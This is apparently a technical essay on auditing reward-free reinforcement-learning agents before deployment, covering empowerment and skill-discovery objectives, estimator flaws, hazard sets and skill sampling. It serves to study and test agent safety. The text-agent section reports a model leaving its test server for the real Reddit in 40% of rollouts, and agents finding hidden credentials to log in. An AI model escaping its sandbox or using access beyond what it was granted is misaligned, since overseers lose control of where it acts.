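# Auditing agents trained on reward-free control objectives before deployment

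## Agents trained without a task reward, and what an auditor is left to check

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. A scoring rule turns the results of the agent's actions into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more of it. Usually a person writes the scoring rule for a specific task, such as winning a game, walking forwards or putting a block in a box. Some researchers instead use a reward-free control objective, which leaves out the task and scores the agent on its influence over its surroundings, how many distinguishable behaviours it has learned, or how many different situations it has visited. They do this because good task rewards are hard to write, and because an agent that already controls its surroundings may learn a later task quickly.

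An auditor can check a warehouse robot's behavior against its intended task, but an agent trained to increase its own influence doesn't have a task yet. This makes it difficult to decide whether to deploy the agent. Published audits of such agents are scarce, and most of the methods an auditor could use come from work on other kinds of system, so it helps to be exact about what the training determined and what it left open.

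### States, policies and occupancy

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) lists its parts: a set of states (descriptions of the situation at one moment), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and training changes the policy. A rollout is one recorded run of the agent from a starting state to a stopping point.

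The state occupancy of a policy summarises many rollouts at once. It is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state:

$$p^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s)$$

Equivalently, if we stop the agent after each step with probability 1 − γ, the occupancy p(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. If a reward r depends only on the state, the policy's expected total discounted reward is the sum of p(s)·r(s) over all states, divided by 1 − γ. Anyone who knows the occupancy can therefore score the policy against any such reward, including one invented after training.

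In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) work in a setting with states, actions and transitions but no reward function, which they call a controlled Markov process. An observer can still measure where the agent goes and how often, but nothing in the model ranks one destination above another, so the training algorithm needs some other quantity to maximize.

### Three families of reward-free objective

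All the usual substitutes borrow from information theory or from counting. Entropy, H(X), measures uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone observes it. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Empowerment applies this to an agent's actions and their consequences. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a paper of 2005, treat the agent as the sender on a communication channel: it "transmits" by choosing a sequence of actions, and the "message" arrives as whatever its sensors register some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that any way of choosing the actions could get through. When the sensors register the full state, the definition for H steps is

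$$\mathcal{E}_H(s) = \max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})} I(A_0,\dots,A_{H-1};\,S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

It is zero when nothing the agent does makes any difference to what it senses.

The maximum in that formula matters a good deal for an audit. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that papers have sometimes treated as one. Potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of behaviours could achieve from a given state, so it is a property of the state. Effective empowerment is the value that a particular trained policy achieves from that state. The paper also replaces fixed action sequences with policies that react to what happens, and the fixed horizon H with the random stopping time described above.

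Skill discovery trains one policy to behave in many ways. The policy takes an extra input z, and a skill is the behaviour it produces when z stays at one value. In Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, each training episode starts by drawing a z at random and keeping it to the end. A second network, the classifier q, looks at each state the agent visits and guesses which z is in force. The policy then receives

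$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that z in the first place. Suppose there are four equally likely skills. If the current state leaves the classifier certain of the right one, the reward is log 1 − log ¼, or 2 bits (the paper uses natural logarithms, in which the same reward is about 1.39). If the classifier can only guess, q is also ¼ and the reward is zero. If it puts just 5% on the right skill the reward is negative. On average these rewards give a lower bound on the mutual information between z and the visited states, and training pushes that bound up. The full objective also pays each skill for acting as randomly as it can, which drives the skills apart, since a skill that wanders near its neighbours soon becomes hard to identify.

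The remaining family rewards novelty or spread. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe several variants: a bonus that is larger for less-visited states (for example 1/√N(s), where N(s) counts past visits), a bonus equal to the error of a model that tries to predict the next state, and a bonus based on an estimate of how varied the collected data are. Written as a single target, the spread version maximises the entropy of the state occupancy:

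$$H(p^{\pi}) = -\sum_{s} p^{\pi}(s)\log_2 p^{\pi}(s)$$

An agent that spends equal time in each of 16 states has an occupancy entropy of 4 bits. An agent that stands still has an occupancy entropy of 0, but it may be in a state of very high empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state explicitly in *Empowerment*, an introductory survey of the work that followed the 2005 paper, that empowerment is used to find preferred states once the local dynamics are known and was never meant to make an agent explore. Two agents labelled "trained without reward" can therefore behave in opposite ways.

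### Four bits, worked by hand

An agent moves in an empty room of 4 × 4 cells. Its five actions are to step north, south, east or west, or to stay still, as in the maze that Salge and colleagues use as their first example. A step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Nothing is random, so each action sequence leads to exactly one final cell.

Because the action sequence determines the final cell, H(S_H | A) is zero and the mutual information is just the entropy of the final cell. Entropy over n possible cells is largest, at log₂ n, when all n are equally likely. The agent could achieve this by picking one action sequence for each reachable cell and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Hence, in a discrete deterministic world, H-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states reachable in H steps. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic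 Motivation* (2014) states that empowerment in such worlds reduces to a measure of mobility.

From any of the four inner cells, the farthest corner is four steps away, so the agent can reach all 16 cells in four steps. That gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits. From a corner, the agent can reach only 13 cells in four steps.

| Steps (H) | Cells reachable from an inner cell | Empowerment, bits | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment, bits |
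|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.46 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 6 | 16 | 4.00 | 16 | 4.00 |

With H = 4, a policy rewarded for empowerment walks to the middle of the room. All four inner cells score 4 bits, so it may stop on any of them or move between them. With H = 6, every cell in the room scores the same, so every policy is optimal, and incidental details of training, not the objective, determine the behaviour an auditor observes.

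Suppose the agent stands on an inner cell with H = 4. Its empowerment is 4 bits, which describes what is available from the cell and is the same whatever policy the agent follows, so it doesn't help predict which of the 16 cells the agent will go to. A policy that always takes the same route ends on one cell, while a policy with four skills that end on four different cells transmits 2 bits. If the agent instead chooses every action uniformly at random, each of the 5⁴ = 625 action sequences is equally likely. Of these, 69 end back on the starting cell and only 6 end in the far corner, and the entropy of the final cell is about 3.8 bits. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that choosing actions uniformly does not in general lead to uniform visits to end states.

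If the far corner becomes a trap, a cell that the agent can enter but never leave, the empowerment of the inner cells does not change, because the trap still counts as one of the 16 distinguishable places to end up. Inside the trap, empowerment is zero because every action has the same outcome; *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) calls such absorbing states "dead". Seeking high empowerment therefore favors staying out of the trap, while spreading a set of skills over all the reachable cells favors including one that enters it. If the corner instead held somebody's medicine cabinet, which the agent could enter and leave freely, neither objective would distinguish it from any other cell.

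(The exact count holds for a fixed horizon. With a random stopping time, two skills that share the start of a route can stop on the same cell, so the stopping place no longer always identifies the skill, even in a deterministic world.)

### What the developer hands over

An auditor may receive one of several objects, and it is worth finding out which before running anything.

One kind of agent trained without a task reward is a policy that seeks high-control states. It takes no extra input and behaves in a definite way from a given start. *The Geometry of Empowerment* describes such a policy in a gridworld where a key opened otherwise closed areas. The policy picked up the key and then went to the centre of the enlarged space.

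The developer may also hand over a policy with a skill input z, which has no definite behaviour until somebody specifies how z will be set, or may hand over this skill policy together with a control-seeking policy. *Scaling Empowered Agents* trains the two jointly. The skill policy provides an estimate of how much control each state offers, and the control-seeking policy uses that estimate as its reward. During data collection, the control-seeking policy runs first, and then a randomly drawn skill takes over. In a simulated task with a gripper and three cubes, the control-seeking policy moved the gripper to the cubes and kept it there, and the skills then knocked the cubes in different directions. An audit of the control-seeking policy alone would have shown the gripper staying near the cubes, but not the skills knocking them.

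The most open-ended deliverable is a behavioural foundation model, a policy trained on reward-free data that produces a behaviour for any reward function supplied later. A simpler approach is to keep a fixed collection of trained skills and, once a reward is supplied, pick the skill with the highest expected return. In both cases, the customer's reward determines much of what the agent does, and that reward doesn't exist at the time of the audit.

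The auditor also needs to know which variables the developer measured control over. Ji and colleagues trained the same simulated four-legged body twice in an arena with a ball. When the objective covered all 42 degrees of freedom, including joint angles and positions, the control-seeking policy walked to the middle of the arena. When it covered only the position of the ball, the policy went and stood by the ball. The default behaviour differed because of the choice of variables, which nobody could determine by inspecting the finished network.

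### What the task reward used to supply

Yu and colleagues describe a hand-written reward for a standard simulated walker, with a bonus for staying up, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for effort. This reward gives an auditor three things with almost no extra work. The first is a pass mark, since walkers can be compared by their return. The second is a definition of failure, which includes falling over. The third is a reason of sorts for each action, since the auditor can ask whether it raised the expected return.

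Yu and colleagues warn that a badly written reward invites reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing what its designer intended. But even a flawed task reward is an attempt to specify what somebody wanted, so an auditor can compare the agent's behaviour with it.

A reward-free agent also has a training signal, but it is less useful than a task reward for judging whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable. The skills that Eysenbach and colleagues trained on a simulated running robot included running forwards and backwards, doing flips, and falling over. Falling over counts as a good skill under their objective if a classifier can recognise it. An auditor can also use the objective to explain an action, for example by showing that it led to a state that offers more control, but that explanation doesn't establish whether the action was acceptable.

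So the auditor has to supply the standard and write it down before looking at results. Its central part is the hazard set, the states or events the auditor has declared unacceptable. Engineers who verify ordinary controllers already declare unsafe states, and the idea carries over with little change. Some hazards are single states, such as a robot at the bottom of the stairs. Others are events that can be identified only from a stretch of a rollout, such as carrying an object out of the room where it belongs.

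When a hazard can do its damage in a single visit, the auditor should count the rollouts that enter the hazard set, because state occupancy can badly understate the risk. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every rollout enters the hazard set exactly once, at step 100. The occupancy of the hazard set is then 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.4%, even though 100% of rollouts enter it.

Along with the hazard set, the auditor has to list the permitted side effects, stating which objects the agent may move, use up or block, and how much. A rule against all side effects would fail nearly all of these agents, because their objective favors changing their surroundings. Knocking objects about is harmless if they are toy cubes but may not be if they are glassware.

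The last part of the standard is the stated operating conditions: the starting states, how long a run lasts, who or what else is present, and who sets z or writes the later reward. Starting states need particular care with skill policies. According to Ji and colleagues in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, skill-learning methods generally assume a fixed starting state, and the skills they learn are specific to it. Testing only from that state would not show how the policy behaves from harder ones.

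### Three questions to keep apart

Once the standard is written, an auditor can ask what the agent does by default, what it can be made to do, and what it would do in a new setting. The answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

The default question is how the agent behaves as delivered, under the stated operating conditions. For a control-seeking policy, the auditor records rollouts and counts how many enter the hazard set. For a skill policy, the auditor must first specify the distribution from which the skill z will be drawn in use, then average the results over that distribution. A behavioural foundation model has no default behaviour until someone supplies a reward or a rule for choosing a reward.

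An average over inputs can hide the worst outcome a user can make the agent produce. Suppose a policy has 100 skills, and one always ends in the hazard set while the other 99 never do. Sampling the skills uniformly produces a hazard in 1% of rollouts, but a user who finds the z for the hazardous skill can produce one every time. Which rate matters more depends on who will have access to z in deployment, which the auditor has to learn from the operating conditions. A high empowerment score is only loosely related to what a user can make the agent do. It suggests that many outcomes are available, but it does not identify them or show that the trained skills can reach them all.

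How an agent will behave in new settings is the hardest question to answer from a record of past rollouts. In the gridworlds of *The Geometry of Empowerment*, dividing a room with a wall and a narrow opening moved the high-empowerment states from the centre to the opening, where the agent can quickly enter either side. If a floor plan changed in this way, an agent that seeks such states could stand in the doorway instead of the middle of the room, and so inconvenience or endanger people who need to get through. But this prediction applies to an agent trained in the new layout. The delivered policy has weights fitted to the old one, so it may go to the doorway, keep heading for the old centre, or do something that neither layout would explain.

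## What task-free scores show about an agent

Training without a task reward still produces a score, because the algorithm needs some quantity to increase. For an empowerment-seeking agent, this score estimates, in bits, how much control the agent has. Before using the score to decide whether an agent passes, an auditor with no task to test against needs to know how the algorithm computes it and how poorly it can reflect the agent's behavior.

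### How SEE estimates empowerment

Potential empowerment is a maximum over every behaviour the agent could follow from a state, and even a small gridworld allows too many to check. A 5 × 5 grid with five actions has up to 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, deterministic policies. For such a grid, Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, drew 500 random reward functions for each starting cell, solved for the best policy under each function, and looked for the mix of those policies that transmitted the most information. Their figure is a lower bound on the true value because leaving policies out cannot raise the maximum.

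Larger environments need a different approach. *Scaling Empowered Agents* introduces an algorithm named SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), which uses the agent's own learned skills as a sample of everything it could do. In the robot experiments, one round of training goes like this:

1. The control-seeking policy runs for 100 steps from a reset and hands over at whatever state it has reached.
2. The algorithm draws a skill input z at random and runs the skill policy for another 300 steps without changing z.
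3. A classifier learns to guess z from two states in the rollout, an earlier one and a later one. The gap between them is random, with an average of 100 steps.
4. The skill policy receives more reward the further the classifier's guess beats chance, so the skills become easier to tell apart.
5. For any state, the algorithm averages the reward it expects from eight randomly drawn skills started there. This average is the state's estimated empowerment, and the control-seeking policy receives it as a reward.

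In the ideal case the estimate sits at the bottom of a chain of inequalities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(z\mid s_0,s_+)}{p(z)}\right]\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)$$

Here s₀ is the state where the skill starts, s₊ is a later state, and q and p(z) mean the same as in the skill-discovery reward. The estimate is lower than effective empowerment whenever the classifier's probabilities differ from the true ones. Effective empowerment is in turn lower than potential empowerment whenever a better set of skills exists.

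Both gaps can be large. In the 4 × 4 room worked through earlier, an inner cell offers 4 bits over four steps, but a policy with four skills that end on four different cells transmits only 2 bits. If the classifier always assigns the right skill a probability of 70%, the estimate is log₂(0.7/0.25), or about 1.5 bits. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has little control, since a poor classifier or half-trained skills would also produce one. SEE's estimate compares the true skill with 1,023 random ones, so it can't exceed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however much control the agent has.

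In practice, the estimate may not even be a lower bound. SEE takes the average from another neural network that predicts future reward, and that network can overestimate. The algorithm also reuses old experience under new skill labels, and the paper acknowledges that this introduces bias. For the first 30% of training, SEE leaves out the term that turns the classifier's raw output into a probability, because the term discourages exploration. It phases the term in over the next 50%, so only values from the last 20% of training estimate the bound. An auditor who wants a real lower bound can freeze the classifier, record fresh rollouts of the delivered policy, and average the log-ratio in the formula. This works even with a bad classifier, because the left-hand inequality holds for any classifier that outputs proper probabilities.

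### Large scores from small movements

SEE's three continuous-control experiments show how much the score depends on what the classifier can see. Two used a four-legged body and a ball, and in both the policy observed everything. In Ant, the classifier saw all 42 variables, and the skills fanned out from the middle of the arena. In AntSoccer, it saw only the ball's two coordinates, and the skills were kicking and dribbling the ball in different directions. The third experiment, with a gripper and cubes, used the BuilderBench benchmark, and its classifier saw the cubes' nine coordinates. The results come from five training runs per setting, tested in 128 randomised environments.

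An Ant agent could earn a high score without touching the ball. Conversely, the AntSoccer score does not directly measure where the legs go or what they knock over on the way to the ball. If the auditor's hazard set involves an object that the classifier had no data on, the score provides no usable information about that hazard.

Including more variables doesn't solve this, because it gives the agent more ways to raise its score through trivial changes. One version of SEE used a conditional estimator, which trains its classifier only on skills launched from recorded starting states. This follows the definition of empowerment more closely than the default, which takes the earlier state from anywhere along a rollout. In AntSoccer and BuilderBench, the conditional estimator still produced sensible behaviour. In Ant, which has 42 variables, the classifier and the skills converged on tiny perturbations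 that reliably identified each skill, so the score was high even though the control-seeking policy hardly moved.

Continuous variables make this possible because there is no smallest difference between two positions, so a precise enough classifier could extract any number of bits from one joint. Ji and colleagues set a limit by adding random noise to the states before passing them to the classifier, so that skills have to differ by more than the noise. The score therefore depends on the amount of noise. Suppose skills differ only in where they place one joint, and those positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula for a Gaussian channel gives ½ log₂(1 + 0.5²/σ²) bits, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The same joint movements would score 3.3 bits at σ = 0.05, the value in the two ant experiments, and 5.6 bits at σ = 0.01, the value in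 BuilderBench.

A more flexible classifier also made the score a poor guide to behaviour. In Ant, measured empowerment was higher than with standard SEE, but the agent covered less ground and ended further from the centre. In AntSoccer, the same change produced skills that barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 with the standard classifier. In the paper's remaining experiment, a survival game, one variant's score collapsed even though the agent achieved a lot. Scores from different methods aren't comparable either. VIM, a 2015 estimator that the paper used as a baseline, gave very large values early in training for agents that mostly stood still.

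For these reasons, *Scaling Empowered Agents* also reports ordinary physical measurements, such as the distance from the gripper to the nearest cube and how far each skill moved the ball. An auditor should do the same, because if a score rises by 3 bits and nothing in the room moves farther than before, the rise is more likely to come from the estimator than from a change in the agent's behavior.

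### What a score implies about later tasks

Even an accurate score would need some connection to what people can do with the agent. Salge and colleagues had proposed that empowerment prepares an agent for a wide range of goals, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* tests this mathematically. After training, somebody draws a reward at random and picks whichever skill earns the most under it. The reward for each state is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero, and its variance is the number of states (the paper also allows an uneven weighting). J(s₀) is the average reward of the chosen skill. In a tabular world, meaning one with a finite list of states,

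$$J(s_0)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where c is about 0.8 and the effective empowerment is in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69). The divisor is close to 2, so the average reward is at least about half the effective empowerment.

The proof first shows that choosing the best skill is at least as good as choosing between one particular skill and the average of all the skills. The gain from the latter choice depends on how far that skill's state occupancy is from the average. The proof then shows that the information can be large only if these distances are large.

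The bound can be very loose. The argument also holds for final cells after a fixed number of steps, so it applies to the four skills in the 16-cell room. Their 2 bits, or 1.39 natural units, guarantee an average reward of only 0.69. The actual average is about 4.1, which is the expected largest of four draws from a reward distribution with a standard deviation of 4. In the paper's small experiments, the bound tightened as actions became more reliable and loosened as the number of skills grew.

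A higher score also doesn't mean a better agent. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. From the first, two skills each reach their own end state every time. From the second, three skills each reach their own end state with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. These probabilities work out to an empowerment of 1 bit for the first state and 0.57 bits for the second, so an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the first. Yet the average adapted reward is 0.80 for the first state and 0.95 for the second, because under a random reward, three unreliable skills are worth more than two reliable ones.

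The guarantee does not hold in continuous worlds with smooth rewards, where an agent can score highly with skills that end in almost the same place, much as the Ant earned its score by twitching. In the paper's counterexample, K skills end at K different points inside a ball of radius ε. Their empowerment is γ log K, but for any reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the expected rewards of two skills differ by at most 2γε. With 1,024 skills, γ = 0.99 and a ball one millimetre in radius, empowerment is 9.9 bits, but a reward that changes by at most 1 per metre differs by at most 0.002 between skills.

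Uneven reward priors cause a different failure. Suppose each draw of the reward gives every end state the same value, and only that value varies between draws. Every skill then gets the same reward, so J is zero, however much information the skills carry. More generally, the bound is proportional to the square root of the reward's smallest variance in any direction. If the auditor writes a hazard set as a reward, that reward depends on only a few states or events, so its smallest variance is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. So neither a high score nor a low one establishes whether the agent can be steered into a hazard.

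### What to ask the developer for

If a developer reports only "7 bits of empowerment", the auditor lacks most of the information needed to interpret that number. The results above suggest asking the developer for at least the following.

- *Variables.* Ask which variables the classifier saw, separately from those the policy saw, and how much noise the developer added to them. Compare the list with the objects and people in the hazard set.
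- *Horizon.* Ask for the discount factor γ or the number of steps. Whether the opening in a divided gridworld attracts the agent can depend on it. With an opening in the corner, the highest scores lay there at γ = 0.95, which looks about 20 steps ahead, but in the middle of each half at γ = 0.5, about two steps. A hazard that takes a minute to develop won't show up in a score that covers two seconds.
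- *Starting states.* Ask where the skills started when the developer computed the estimate. SEE launches its skills from states that its control-seeking policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues removed this handover and trained both policies from the same start, the control-seeking policy no longer got to the middle of the arena and didn't reach the cubes consistently. A score for a state that the agent rarely visited in training is an extrapolation.
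- *Estimator.* Ask for the code, and whether the reported values include the normalising term. The way the developer draws skills matters as well. In one two-skill example from *The Geometry of Empowerment*, drawing both skills equally often yields 0.311 bits, and the best uneven mix yields 0.322. A continuous skill space avoids this small loss.
- *Seeds.* Each training run starts from random numbers set by a seed, and two runs of the same code can end in different behaviour. Ask for each run's result as well as the mean, and for the score of the exact network that the developer wants to deploy. SEE's main results average five seeds and its comparisons of design choices use three, so one run that has fallen into the twitching solution could easily disappear into an average.

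If the developer can't supply these, the auditor can still use the number to describe the training run, but shouldn't compare it with anything else.

### Scores computed from recorded behaviour

An auditor can also set the training score aside and compute a new one from logs. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) proposed this in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* as a way to compare task-free objectives without training a new agent for each. They recorded the entire training history of seven agents in three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge), and of five of those agents in a wood-chopping task in Minecraft. The logs cover 26 agent-environment pairs and about 2.1 billion time steps. In seven of the pairs the agent was reward-free, training only on a novelty bonus. Eleven pairs involve a task reward, and in the other eight the agent acted at random or did nothing.

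Screen images rarely repeat exactly, which makes it hard to count how often an agent visits each one. Matusch and colleagues therefore shrank every image to 8 × 8 grey cells with four possible brightness levels per cell. They counted how often each coarse image, followed by each action, led to each next image, and computed three scores from the counts. Input entropy measures how widely the agent's images spread. Information gain measures how much the agent could have learned about the rules of the game. The remaining score is a one-step version of effective empowerment,

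$$E = H(a\mid x) - H(a\mid x,x')$$

where x is the current image, a is the action and x′ is the next image. It is high when the agent's actions vary and an observer could work out from the next image which action it took.

The researchers correlated the scores with task reward and with human similarity. To measure human similarity, they took all the distinct images that either the agent or recorded human players had seen, and calculated the share that both had seen.

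| Correlation with | Empowerment | Information gain | Input entropy | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Task reward | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that task-free scores may be more useful than task reward for designing agents that behave like human players. The similarity measure may explain part of the pattern, because it counts images visited, and an agent that visits more of them has more chances to match a human's. When they replaced it with a measure that compares how often the images occur, the correlation between human similarity and task reward fell from 0.67 to 0.26, and the correlation between human similarity and input entropy fell to 0.77.

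The empowerment column is the most relevant for an auditor, and the individual results behind it are odd. In Breakout, the agent that pressed buttons at random had the highest empowerment of all seven, narrowly ahead of a curiosity-driven agent and clearly ahead of one trained to win. Almost every action in Breakout moves the paddle, and random play maximizes H(a | x). In Montezuma's Revenge, a curiosity-driven agent that earned essentially no task reward had the highest empowerment.

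The formula has a worse problem at the opposite extreme, when an agent always takes the same action in a given situation. H(a | x) is then zero, so the score is zero. A robot that pushes the same shelf over every time it passes would score no higher than one that never moves. Fully trained policies often behave this way. To detect their influence, the auditor has to change some of the agent's actions, for example by replacing them with "do nothing", and compare the results.

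Small changes to the calculation can also reverse a score's correlation with task reward. Among the versions of information gain that Matusch and colleagues tried, the one that counted each distinct transition once had a correlation of 0.49, while the one that counted every repeat had a correlation of −0.44. The images are also coarse. Each of the 64 cells covers roughly 20 × 26 pixels of the original Atari screen, so a hazard smaller than that may not change any cell's brightness level. Finally, the scores cover an agent's whole lifetime and mix its early behaviour with its final behaviour, so an auditor assessing the delivered policy should log that policy alone.

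### Scoring agents that act through text

Counting is unreliable when the observations are text, because it would treat "the agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x = 1, y = 2" as different states. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) developed an estimator for this case, called EELMA, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They tested it on language models whose prompts included goals, so using it on a reward-free agent means applying it to a different kind of system. The calculation uses only what the agent observed, what it did next, and a later observation, so it needs no goal or reward.

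EELMA measures how much a single action reveals about the future, averaged over the states the agent visits. One network turns each text into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning end up close together. Two scoring functions then learn to pick the true later observation out of a batch of decoys from other rollouts. One sees the current observation and the action, and the other sees only the current observation. Subtracting their scores leaves the contribution of the action:

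$$\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*)}-\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o)}{P(o_*)}=\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*\mid o)}$$

where o is the current observation, a is the action and o\* is the later observation. In practice each learned score also contains an error term, and the two errors need not cancel. They vanish only with perfect training and an unlimited number of decoys. Each scoring function trains on a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound on anything, so EELMA's output can be too high or too low.

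Song and colleagues checked EELMA's estimates in text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, both small enough to calculate the true values. Across states, the Spearman correlation between estimates and true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. With paraphrased observations, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the gridworld and 0.13 in the puzzle, while direct counting was off by 0.30 and 0.44. The correlations are good evidence that EELMA ranks states well in small, closed worlds. Nobody can compute the true values for a website, so the scores there can only be checked against some other measure.

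Song and colleagues used task performance for that check, with mixed results. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, they compared four models. Empowerment and task reward correlated strongly on three of the four sites (Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) but not on the shopping site. The correlation across all sites pooled together was 0.39. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they compared three sizes of one model. In the airline tasks, larger models had both more empowerment and more reward. In the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the order reversed because the smaller models invented invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages they received raised their empowerment.

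On WebArena's Reddit tasks, the model Qwen2.5-32B performed badly but had a surprisingly high task-free score. In 40% of its rollouts it had left the test server for external sites such as the real Reddit, where it found plenty of new pages. The researchers treat this as a distortion of the score, which is right for measuring ability, but for an audit it would be one of the most important findings in the logs. They noticed it because the score was out of line with task reward. That comparison isn't available for a reward-free agent, so an auditor would have to read the logs behind high scores routinely.

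EELMA also scores individual actions, so it can help to choose which parts to read. Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 rollouts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.094, although logging in earned no reward. Most of the reliable difference came from the password. For usernames alone, the gap between valid and invalid entries was not statistically significant.

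The negative numbers are a sign of residual bias, since the true quantity can't fall below zero. An error of about 0.1 bits is small compared with the score for a successful login, but it could hide a subtler action. Still, an auditor with thousands of rollouts could sort the actions by score and read the highest-scoring ones first. In WebArena, the extra computation was about 5% of that used to collect the rollouts.

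### Influence and harm

None of these scores measures whether the agent's influence is harmful. Mutual information does not depend on what the outcomes are, so putting a medicine cabinet in the corner of the 16-cell room did not change the score. In the login experiment, an employee's assistant and an intruder with a stolen password would open the same pages and get about the same score.

The adaptation theorem has the same symmetry. Its random rewards have mean zero, so for every reward there is an equally likely one with all the signs reversed. Any guarantee the theorem gives about an agent's usefulness to a customer also applies to someone who wants the opposite.

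Song and colleagues recommend pairing empowerment with explicit safety checks. In an audit, the score is most useful for comparing two versions of the same agent, measured with the same variables, horizon, starting states and estimator. A large rise suggests either that the new version can do something the old one couldn't or that the estimator is giving a high score to another twitch. The auditor has to look at the behaviour to find out which.

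## Inspecting the learned skills

The most direct way to learn what a skill policy does is to run it and watch. Researchers who publish skill-discovery methods already do this, usually to show that the skills are varied. An auditor wants to find the bad skills, including rare ones, which takes more runs and some thought about which to do.

### An inspection procedure

The auditor needs the frozen policy, the distribution p(z) used to sample skills during training, a simulator or a fenced-off test area, and the hazard set. The inspection has six steps.

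1. *Sample z.* Draw values from the distribution that the deployed system will use, then add values that the policy accepts but training rarely produced. If the developer drew a z of 64 numbers from a standard normal distribution, nearly every z had a length near 8, and fewer than one in 100 million was shorter than 4. A z of all zeros, which a software fault could easily supply, is a long way from anything in training.
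2. *Run each skill* from several starting states, and repeat the run if the policy or the surroundings are random.
3. *Summarise each rollout* in physical terms: where the agent ended, how far each listed object moved, the highest speed and contact force, and when (if ever) the rollout entered the hazard set.
4. *Cluster the summaries*, so that a person can review a few dozen kinds of behaviour instead of a thousand recordings.
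5. *Label the clusters* in words.
6. *Search between and around the samples.* If two neighbouring values of z behave very differently, try values between them. If a rollout nearly enters the hazard set, try values close to its z.

The output is a map from skills and starting states to behaviours, with a list of the combinations that caused trouble.

Using too few clusters can hide a hazard. Aktas, Gamsiz and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Skill Discovery for Conditional Multi-Level Planning* (a 2024 preprint, since revised to include tests of 2025 models), trained networks to sort unlabelled robot demonstrations into a fixed number of slots. Because these skills came from demonstrations, the evidence comes from a different kind of system. With five slots, 27 of 100 networks put all the demonstrations of each skill into a single slot. With three slots, 73 of 100 did, but they also had to merge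 different skills. In an audit, a cluster called "moves to the shelf" might contain both skills that stop at the shelf and skills that hit it. Extra clusters only add reading time, so it's better to use too many than too few, and to check the hazard record of every rollout instead of one representative per cluster.

### How many skills to sample

Some hazards show up within a few test runs. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated cheetah robot from camera images with METRA, a skill-discovery method explained below. The robot flipped over in more than 70% of test episodes. At that rate, three random runs have a 97% chance of including at least one flip.

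Rare hazards are more expensive to find. Suppose a fraction f of the skill space is hazardous and every skill in that fraction enters the hazard set when run. The chance that n random samples all miss is (1 − f)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of at least one hit requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| Hazardous share of the skill space | Random samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
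| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If each skill in the hazardous 1% causes harm in only one run out of five, then 0.2% of runs are expected to cause harm, and the auditor needs 1,497 runs. A set of 299 clean runs is good evidence against a hazardous region of 1% or more, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. These still matter because a user who can set z needs only one hazardous value to cause harm.

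The figure of 299 doesn't depend on how many numbers z contains, but the size of a grid does. With ten values for each number, a grid has 100 points when z has two numbers, 10,000 when it has four and 10⁶⁴ when it has 64. All three sizes of z occur in practice. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) used two numbers for a simulated ant and a humanoid and four for another four-legged robot, and ran CIC, an older method, with 64.

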